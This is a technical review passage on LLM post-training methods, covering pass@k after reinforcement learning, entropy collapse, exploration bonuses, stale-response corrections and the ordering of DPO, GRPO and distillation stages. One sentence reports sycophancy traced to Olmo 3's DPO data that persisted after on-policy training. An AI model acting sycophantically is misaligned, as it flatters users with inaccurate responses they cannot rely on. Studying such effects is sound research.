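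Others disagreed. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable subtasks lets a model build complex solutions it lacked before. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step solution right half the time succeeds on about 0.1% of attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds on about 35%. The model has only become more reliable at each step, but it can now solve a problem that it would usually have failed to solve even in 256 attempts.

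A controlled experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explains much of the disagreement. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems of different difficulties. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

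On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond the model's ability. In another test, GRPO could not transfer skills to a new type of story problem when that type made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but it could when the type made up 1%.

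Studies from 2026 still find little gain at large *k* from ordinary training. Cai and colleagues found that it lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model solved only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but its success rate on them was 23.5%, so they are weak evidence about harder problems. The same paper found that longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning, on top of a much larger improvement in formatting.

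In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested whether higher accuracy has to come with fewer solvable problems. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO and evaluated it on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They also built a hybrid in which the base model writes the response, but the trained model supplies the token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differ, which is at about 4% of positions.

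| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After GRPO | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model did about as well in one attempt as the base model did in four (pass@4 of 20.8%), but this advantage was gone by 256 attempts. The hybrid kept most of the accuracy gain and solved more problems than the trained model at *k* = 256, by 0.8 to 11.0 points (95% interval). Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Generating 92% of responses entirely with the trained model and the rest with the base model reached only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining the models within a response. The hybrid runs both models at every token, so it is more a research tool than a practical way to generate text.

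Evidence as of late 2026 suggests that training on problems like those a model already covers mostly makes it more reliable, though it sometimes loses rare solutions. The evidence also suggests that training slightly beyond that range can make new problems solvable, provided the model sometimes succeeds. The experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what models can learn to solve in much larger training runs.

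### Adding solutions from other models

DPO on other models' responses raised the pass@k of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every *k* up to 32, even though the model's outputs had lower entropy, meaning it was more certain of each token. The preference pairs came from delta learning. The developers conclude that DPO expanded what the model could solve.

This result is hard to compare directly with Yue and colleagues' because the crossovers they found often came at *k* above 32, and because the model that wrote Olmo 3's chosen responses was stronger than the one being trained. The result does show that offline training can improve the starting point for sampling. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model first trained with DPO averaged 74.1 across the benchmarks, compared with 71.9 for one that went straight from supervised training to reinforcement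 learning, although each figure comes from a single run.

Cai and colleagues used outside responses more sparingly. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the limit of the model's ability. They then picked 20 problems near that limit, briefly fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. Two of the three benchmarks were AIME papers, where one problem changes the score by 3.3 points, but the average covers five models. A small number of outside solutions may therefore be enough for the model to start producing correct answers that reinforcement learning can reinforce.

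### How a policy stops trying alternatives

Entropy collapse is the tendency of a policy to become so certain of its choices that it stops trying alternatives. The entropy of the next token is

$$H=-\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. Developers usually track the average over all the tokens in a batch of rollouts. That average can hide changes at the few uncertain tokens which, according to work summarised in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), often mark the points where a solution could take different paths.

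A policy can collapse onto one method even when the alternatives are also correct. Suppose a policy uses a common method 90% of the time and a rare one 5% of the time, both always correct, and gets the answer wrong in the other 5%. In the simplest model, each outcome has one adjustable score, called a logit, whose gradient is the outcome's probability times its advantage. Both methods have an advantage of 0.05, so the gradient is 0.045 for the common method and 0.0025 for the rare one. After one update with a step size of 10, the common method's probability is 94.5% and the rare one's is 3.4%. The rare method loses probability even though it is always correct, because the policy samples it less often and so reinforces it less.

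*DAPO* counters this with its higher upper clip limit. Yue and colleagues tested several other remedies:

- Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k, but the base model still overtook the trained one.
- Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, so staying close to the reference model did not preserve rare solutions.
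- Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped a little but did not close the gap.

The temperature result suggests that adding randomness after training can't restore the solutions that training made unlikely. Entropy is also an incomplete measure of exploration, as Olmo 3's DPO model shows, so developers should track pass@k on held-out problems alongside it.

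### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Reinforcement learning isn't always the stage that removes the most variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They drew 16 responses per prompt and measured diversity as the average distance between vectors representing the responses' meanings. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

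| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning on the base model only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the reasoning model's large early loss of diversity to its supervised data, because only two teacher models wrote the responses. The chat model learned from a wider range of sources. Its supervised stage started from the reasoning model's supervised checkpoint and recovered a median of 40% of the diversity lost there. DPO then removed more diversity from the chat model, which had more left, than from the reasoning model. The order of the stages therefore affects how much each one appears to remove. Some tasks were exceptions. For example, reinforcement learning cut the chat model's diversity on school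 mathematics by 37% of the base level.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Among correct responses alone, 83% of the drop in variety remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a coding test. This also affects how to interpret the 93% in the last row, because models trained only with reinforcement learning got 49% to 61% of school mathematics problems right on one attempt, compared with 93% for the reasoning model, and so had more wrong answers that could vary.

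The measurements cover final answers, with the reasoning text removed, so they don't show how many solution paths the reasoning model still explores. Vocabulary can also be a misleading measure of diversity. On story writing, the reasoning model's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more alike in meaning. Turning off its written reasoning did not restore the diversity. A developer who wants varied samples for reinforcement learning should first check how many sources the supervised data came from.

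### Exploration bonuses

Deliberate exploration changes what the policy tries during training. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, add one term to online DPO and call the result XPO. In each round, the current policy writes one response to a prompt and the reference model writes another, ỹ. After a judge has compared them, XPO trains the policy on all the pairs so far:

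$$\min_{\pi}\;\sum_i L_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{(i)}(\pi)\;+\;\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

The number α sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising the added term shifts the policy's probability from responses the reference model often gives to ones it rarely gives, while the DPO loss still trains the policy to rank the judged pairs correctly. The bonus is a form of optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning. The policy tries unfamiliar responses as if they might be better, and each one either earns a high reward or is found to be poor.

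In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, two policies had the same DPO loss, but one drifted to C, which nobody had judged. The average of log π over the reference model's responses is −1.25 for the policy that stays close and −3.47 for the one that drifts, so the XPO objective favours the drifting policy. With fixed data, that drift could go uncorrected, but in XPO the policy generates C in the next round and the judge evaluates it.

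Xie and colleagues prove that ordinary online DPO can fail without such a bonus. They construct a case with two possible responses in which the reference model rarely gives the better one. With substantial probability, online DPO then stays at least 0.125 below the best achievable objective for up to ½e^{1/(8β)} rounds. That is 6 rounds when β is 0.05, but about 134,000 when β is 0.01. XPO needs a number of rounds that grows roughly as

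$$T\;\propto\;\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε is the allowed shortfall and |Π| the number of policies under consideration. *C* measures how well the best possible set of responses could cover all those policies, so it can be small even when the reference model covers them badly. The guarantee still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which is hard because the bonus makes the problem non-convex.

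They tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, with a preference model as the judge:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard (chat) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO in rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| DPO in rounds, best and worst of 8 responses | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO beat ordinary DPO by about 2 points on both chat benchmarks, but Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift those scores by 3 to 4 points. The last row shows an existing model trained with four times as many generated responses. It did better than XPO on two of the three benchmarks, so a developer who can easily generate more responses may gain as much from choosing among them as from XPO's bonus. Two other groups proposed similar bonuses at about the same time and also reported gains.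 The theory behind these bonuses is stronger than the evidence from this test.

### When the base model almost never succeeds

A bonus can reduce the number of judgements needed without making good responses easy to find. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count judgements and generated samples separately. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that accesses the model by sampling needs at least about this many samples:

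$$\min\left\{\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

Here π* is the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective and R_max is the highest possible reward. Suppose only one response is good, with a reward of 1, and the base model gives it once in a million attempts. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy gives it 99.8% of the time, so the ratio is about 998,000. An algorithm would need on the order of a million samples, however it chose which ones to have judged. Kim and colleagues show that on-policy DPO improves its own coverage, but this doesn't remove the need for that many samples, because their first batch has to be large enough to contain the rare responses.

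The same analysis also shows that, for the simplified policies in the proof, no method that explores only with the policies it trains, as XPO does, can keep both the number of judgements and the computing time manageable in every case, even when the base model covers good responses well. Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling as an alternative. It uses extra computation to sample from the base model and narrow the search. It needs few judgements, but its running time grows polynomially with the coverage ratio, so it still becomes impractical when good responses are extremely rare.

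Exploring step by step can further reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a good response requires 20 correct choices and the base model makes each with probability ½. It gets the whole response right about once in a million attempts, but each choice takes only two attempts on average if the algorithm can return to a partial response and get useful feedback there. Under additional assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that the efficiency of this kind of exploration depends on how well the base model covers individual tokens instead of whole responses. A developer without such feedback can use solutions from another source, as Cai and colleagues did with their teacher. The lower bound doesn't apply to those solutions because they don't come from sampling the base model.

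## Options between fixed data and fresh samples at every step

A developer who can't generate new responses at every update has alternatives to a fixed dataset. They can regenerate the responses every *s* updates, run generation alongside training and accept slightly old samples, or train offline first and switch to on-policy training later.

### Refreshing the responses every s updates

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most direct test of the refresh interval. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two tasks and varied how often the generation engine received the policy's current weights. The mathematics task used NuminaMath problems and a verifier. The chat task used 1,000 real user requests to ChatGPT, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the best and worst responses. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses, so the comparison mainly measures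 the mismatch between responses and policy that builds up during training.

These are the accuracies in mathematics, in percent:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, *s* = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, *s* = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, *s* = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
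| GRPO, *s* = 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The standard errors on Math500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the last four rows are too close to separate. Refreshing every 100 updates, or once per 6,400 prompts, worked as well as refreshing at every update. The interval may not explain the whole gap to offline DPO, because in the mathematics experiments the semi-online and online DPO runs also replaced the reference model at every refresh, while the offline run kept the original one.

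On chat, every DPO run kept the original reference model, so the comparison is cleaner. The gap was also much larger. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the responses on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard:

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
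| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, *s* = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, *s* = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, *s* = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, *s* = 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(The paper's own table has the two middle columns the wrong way round, as a later table in the same paper makes clear. The figures here are in the corrected order.)

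With *s* at 10, DPO came within 2 points of the fully online run on three of the four measures but was 7 points behind on the fourth. An interval of 100 made chat training too unstable to use. Each chat update took 32 prompts, so the 1,000 prompts lasted about 31 updates, and at that interval the policy would have gone through all of them three times between refreshes. A longer interval might work with a larger prompt set, but the experiment did not test this.

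In mathematics, keeping the original reference model or training faster made it more likely that responses would suddenly become very short and less accurate. The model's shorter answers were more often correct early in training, so DPO could train it to produce short answers regardless of correctness. On chat, responses grew longer instead because the reward model scored longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues compensated by using a length-adjusted reward to pick checkpoints.

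Some DPO runs in the same study also diverged without warning, and raising Adam's epsilon reduced the problem. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus this small constant. If epsilon is negligible, a tiny, noisy gradient moves the parameter about as far as a large one. A larger epsilon shrinks the steps that tiny gradients produce. The mathematics runs used an epsilon of 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁸ for chat.

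Adding the supervised loss on the chosen response made no clear difference in mathematics. Neither did computing the loss over every pair of correct and incorrect answers to a prompt, which suggests that online DPO loses little by training on only two responses per prompt. All of these results come from a single starting model.

A longer interval saves time because the engine can generate responses to all the prompts in an interval in parallel, without stopping for new weights. It still has to generate as many responses.

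### Correcting for stale responses

In asynchronous training, a response may come from a version of the policy several updates old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this delay into the time taken to generate the response and the time the finished response waits for the trainer. The policy can change during both. Shortening the queue reduces only the waiting time, so a very long response can be stale even if the trainer uses it immediately.

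Importance weights correct for the difference between the policy that wrote a response and the policy in training. Suppose the old policy gave a certain answer 20% of the time and the current policy gives it 40% of the time. About 20 of every 100 stored responses contain that answer. With a weight of 2 each, they count as 40, the number that fresh sampling would have produced on average. For any quantity *f*, such as the reward,

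$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right]$$

The weight of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small changes compound. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that stale responses can produce very large weights, which make the gradient estimate noisier. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Eight responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one has a weight of 8 and the others have a weight of 1, it falls to about 3.2. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* describes remedies including VCPO, which adjusts the learning rate to the effective sample size, and M2PO, which limits the average squared weight.

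PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own ratio, which they clip, instead of by the product of ratios. This is much less noisy, but it ignores whether the current policy would still have written the text before the token. Suppose the old policy opened a solution with a certain step 50% of the time, and the current policy does so 5% of the time. If both policies continue in the same way after that step, every later token has a ratio of 1 and counts in full, although its exact weight would be 0.1.

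A fixed clipping range also treats fresh and stale tokens alike. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that a narrow range wastes most of the usable tokens, while a wide one lets the stalest tokens change the policy too much. Its method narrows the range only for tokens with a large mismatch, and only on the side where the update would increase that mismatch.

Even fresh responses need a small correction, because the inference engine and the training software compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. *Olmo 3* multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of the training software's probability to the engine's, up to a cap. With a cap of 2, a token with probability 0.3 in the training software and 0.1 in the engine would get a weight of 2 instead of 3.

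Mixture-of-experts models have another source of mismatch because they pass each token through only a few of their subnetworks, and the selection can differ between generation and training. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) trained such a model with 2, 4 and 8 updates per batch of responses. Stable training required both clipping and routing replay, which reuses a recorded selection of subnetworks.

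### How much staleness training tolerates

With the usual clip, accuracy falls as each batch is used for more updates. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for 1,600 updates with GRPO, DAPO and a related method, GSPO. Average accuracy fell for all three when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. However, even with 16 updates, 80% to 95% of the stored tokens were still usable, meaning they passed the paper's test for counting as the current policy's own.

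*DORA* (2026), a report on an asynchronous training system, finds almost no loss from responses up to three versions old. Responses from the latest version were correct 58.9% of the time, and those one version old 55.6%. But the older responses were longer, with a median of 1,495 tokens against 1,015, because a long response is more likely to overlap with a weight update. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap in correctness disappeared. This comparison covers only the quality of the stale responses, not how well a model learns from them. It also suggests that discarding stale samples would remove more of the hard problems than the easy ones.

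In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tested a much longer refresh interval. They trained five models on mathematics for 4,096 updates each and refreshed the responses either every 4 updates, which is a common setting, or every 1,024. The longer interval required only four rounds of generation, though the total number of responses stayed the same.

With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the longer interval lowered average accuracy by 4 to 9 points. As the policy moved away from the one that had generated the responses, more tokens fell outside the range and stopped contributing to the update. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast learning at first, but training later collapsed.

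Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to answers with negative advantages. After many updates, some tokens in these answers were less than a ten-thousandth as likely under the current policy as under the old policy that generated them. These tokens had little direct effect, because a tiny probability ratio also makes the gradient tiny. The tokens after them caused the collapse, because they often had ordinary ratios and so kept a large weight, although the current policy would almost never reach that point in the text. Masking only the very unlikely tokens did not prevent the collapse, but masking the tokens after them did. The final method, μ-GRPO, uses the wide clip and drops any negative-advantage answer that contains a very unlikely token.

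The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and total training time:

| Model | GRPO, every 4 | GRPO, every 1,024 | μ-GRPO, every 1,024 | Hours, GRPO every 4 | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |
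| DeepSeek 7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 51.3 |

μ-GRPO matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of the five models and trained about 1.5 times as fast on average. The largest saving, on Qwen3 8B, came with a loss of about 2 points. M2PO scored 50.1 on that model at the same interval but saved much less time, finishing in 49.7 hours. Tian and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks themselves, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

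The approach also worked when generation and training ran in parallel. On Qwen2.5-Math 7B, raising the maximum lag from 4 to 1,024 updates reduced the trainer's idle time from 24.2% to 0.6%. Average accuracy was 47.7 with μ-GRPO and 47.9 with ordinary GRPO at the shorter lag. In a coding test, μ-GRPO scored 38.6 and took 46 hours, while GRPO scored 39.3 and took 99 hours.

Tian and colleagues also varied the number of generation rounds for the same 4,096 updates:

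| Rounds of generation | Updates per round | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 46.1 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 48.0 |
| 8 | 512 | 47.3 |

With a single round, the starting model writes every response, so training is offline with a GRPO-style loss. This setup scored only 1.6 points below ordinary GRPO with 1,024 refreshes. A few refreshes were enough to eliminate this difference, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs.

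Staleness depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates, because a higher learning rate moves the policy further in each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the refresh interval *S* and the learning rate η on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The average lag between refreshes is (S−1)/2 updates, and their analysis bounds the bias from stale responses by a multiple of the lag times η. In the experiments, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/S. For example, if the limit is 4 × 10⁻⁶ with a refresh every 8 updates, it should be about 1 × 10⁻⁶ with a refresh every 32.

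Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate η. Halving the learning rate can therefore double the time to collapse without making the run stable. A developer who tests a longer interval in a short trial may see only the improvement before the collapse. These runs used plain GRPO at a constant learning rate, and a method that corrects for stale responses could have a higher limit.

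### Offline training first, on-policy training after

A developer can also run the two kinds of training one after the other. *Olmo 3* measures what each stage adds to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from the supervised checkpoint and from the DPO checkpoint. The table gives the average over ten benchmarks and three individual scores:

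| Stages | Average | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Supervised, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Supervised, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Supervised, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points and reinforcement learning alone added 1.8, while the two together added 4.0. The gains nearly add up, partly because DPO helped most with coding and reinforcement learning with following precise instructions. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of about a point mean little.

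The advantage of starting from DPO depended on the task. On problems that reinforcement learning targeted directly, the supervised model usually caught up or came close. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, reinforcement learning helped little and the DPO model kept its lead. The developers found no task where the supervised model clearly finished ahead.

In Olmo's chat models, the on-policy stage gave up some of what DPO had gained. These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter version after each stage:

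| Stage | AIME 2025 | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.2 | 74.4 | 42.2 |
| DPO | 23.3 | 86.6 | 69.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.9 | 93.4 | 59.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter version lost less in the last stage, falling from 43.3 to 40.9 on AlpacaEval. A developer who adds reinforcement learning after DPO should keep measuring chat quality as well as the skills the new stage targets.

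An on-policy stage does not necessarily repair the side effects of an earlier offline stage. For example, the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced to Olmo 3's DPO data persisted after on-policy training.

### When the order of the stages matters

Lanchantin and colleagues trained models on mathematics and chat in both orders, using online DPO throughout. GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks:

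| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both at once | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the model's mathematics score by 12 points, and a chat stage after the mathematics stage erased all the gains from mathematics training. The model kept most of those gains when the mathematics stage came last or when every batch included both tasks. Mathematics training also improved the chat scores of the model that had already trained on chat. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this is because the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and coding questions. The chat scores are not fairly comparable across all rows, because the later chat stage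 used about 100,000 prompts and the chat-only run used 1,000.

A stage can also improve the model while making the next stage less effective. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, studied this with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token a student writes. When they first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a verifier, its accuracy fell from 38.5% to 28.4% during distillation, even though its token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. A short supervised stage on the teacher's correct solutions worked better as preparation. It raised the best accuracy during distillation from 33.6% to 35.4% and prevented the decline that otherwise followed.

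Distillation worked better before reinforcement learning than after it. Acikgoz and colleagues compared student models that had reached similar accuracy through either distillation or supervised training. After reinforcement learning, the distilled students scored higher, and their lead grew as training continued.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) compared the effects on a model's opinions of running DPO before GRPO and GRPO before DPO. They used survey questions where the majority answer differed between two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans. From these they built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each starting with a supervised stage. In the main experiment, only the last stage used uneven shares, and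 the earlier stages used an equal mix of both groups' answers.

The researchers took the model answers that matched either group's majority answer and calculated the share that matched the first group's. A model amplifies an imbalance if this share is further from 50% than the share in the training data. If 70% of the training answers come from one group and 90% of the model's matched answers agree with that group, the amplification is 20 percentage points. When the models answered directly, every sequence of training stages amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. Amplification was strongest when the last stage was supervised training or DPO, weaker when it was GRPO, and weakest when GRPO followed DPO. Having the models reason before answering generally reduced amplification.

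Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model so confident in its answers that GRPO has little to learn from. If a model picks one option 97% of the time, about 78% of groups of 8 contain only that option and give GRPO no gradient. The low amplification may be because the model hardly changed in the last stage, rather than because GRPO handles uneven data better.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this reading. They gave a Llama model a preference for one party in the earlier training stages and tried to remove it in the last one. Another round of supervised training restored equal agreement from every starting point when 40% to 60% of the answers came from the opposing group. DPO needed a clear majority of answers from that group when the initial preference was strong. In some sequences that included GRPO, no mix restored equal agreement, and DPO followed by GRPO kept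 the most of the original preference. A developer who finds an unwanted slant after both stages may have to return to supervised training to remove it.

These models answered by choosing an option number, which allows much less variety than a long response does, so GRPO may be less restricted on other tasks. Liu and colleagues also warn that the ranking of the sequences might change if they scored the models' full probabilities instead of only the most likely answer.

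### Stages in the recipes disclosed by 2026

Published recipes for leading models differ in how they combine the stages. Acikgoz and colleagues describe several patterns:

- DeepSeek-R1 went from supervised training to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- Some recipes from 2026 put on-policy distillation before reinforcement learning.
- Another 2026 recipe alternates reinforcement learning in separate domains with on-policy distillation, which combines the resulting skills in one model.

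Their account covers only these three kinds of training, so it doesn't show how many of the models also had a DPO stage. The April 2026 survey by Zhao and colleagues does list preference optimisation among the stages that recent systems combine, along with supervised training, online reinforcement learning and later transfer from teacher models.

*Limite 1B* (November 2026) describes a small-scale example that includes DPO, using a model with 1 billion parameters. The developers began with distillation on stored responses, then used DPO and two runs of reinforcement learning. They then returned to supervised training, which they found more efficient for some of the skills they still wanted to improve, and extended the context from about 65,000 to 131,000 tokens. They finished with a third run of reinforcement learning.

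The first of those three runs also tested stale data. The developers made an average of 19 updates on the responses from each version of the policy, at a constant learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, to see whether this would bring rapid gains. Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments used one-fifteenth of that rate. A long interval between policy versions and a high learning rate both bring GRPO closer to collapse, so a developer copying these settings should first test them over the full length of the planned run.

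## Which method suits tasks with checkable answers

On-policy training needs a score for every new response, and a verifier can provide accurate scores with little compute. A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses become less like those in that set. Good unit tests remain equally accurate throughout training. When the policy starts making a new kind of mistake, the verifier marks it wrong immediately, whereas a fixed dataset contains only the mistakes of the models that generated its responses.

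A verifier makes offline data cheaper too, because it can turn stored samples into preference pairs without human labels. The choice therefore depends on whether correcting the policy's current mistakes is worth the compute needed to generate responses throughout training.

### Early comparisons of PPO and DPO

Two studies from 2024 found that PPO outperformed DPO on code and mathematics. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Code Llama models on APPS, a set of programming problems whose tests supplied both PPO's rewards and DPO's preference pairs. After supervised training, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO raised this to 44.4%, while DPO lowered it to 34.2%. The researchers generated new responses for DPO in rounds, so a lack of fresh data can't fully explain its poor result.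 Lanchantin and colleagues later found that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO in mathematics.

PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64 and no other adjustments, it cut the same model's score from 38.6% to 18.0%. When Xu and colleagues normalised the advantages, the score recovered to 38.1%. Larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, above the supervised model's score, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy added a final 2.1 points.

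*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on five preference datasets with a 13-billion-parameter model. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO on reasoning and 2.9 points higher on coding. PPO used a learned reward model, not a verifier. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but raised the average over all 11 benchmarks by only 0.6 points. The larger reward model therefore helped most on a task where answers are either right or wrong.

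### Picking the correct program from a list

The most detailed recent comparison is by Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*. They trained models to judge code without running it. Each model reads a programming problem and two to five candidate programs, reasons about them, and names the one that is fully correct. The researchers had already run every program against the problem's tests, so they could check each choice automatically.

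The training set had 50,000 lists, in which the wrong programs passed at most half the tests. Four test sets used different problems. One resembled the training data, one used programs from stronger models, and one used wrong programs that passed 70% to 90% of the tests. The fourth contained misleading claims, such as a comment that the correct program has an error.

All the runs started from reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and made 781 updates. GRPO generated 16 responses to each of 64 prompts per update. For DPO, the researchers sampled 100 responses to every training prompt in advance and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. The table gives average accuracy over the four test sets, where random guessing scores 32.08%:

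| Method | Responses | Learns from | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | Stored | Correct ones only | 18.70 | 39.87 | 58.60 |
| DPO | Stored | Correct and incorrect | 21.11 | 55.88 | 73.89 |
| Online rejection sampling | Fresh | Correct ones only | 32.30 | 52.72 | 67.20 |
| Semi-online GRPO | Refreshed every 4 updates | Correct and incorrect | 38.99 | 55.46 | 75.29 |
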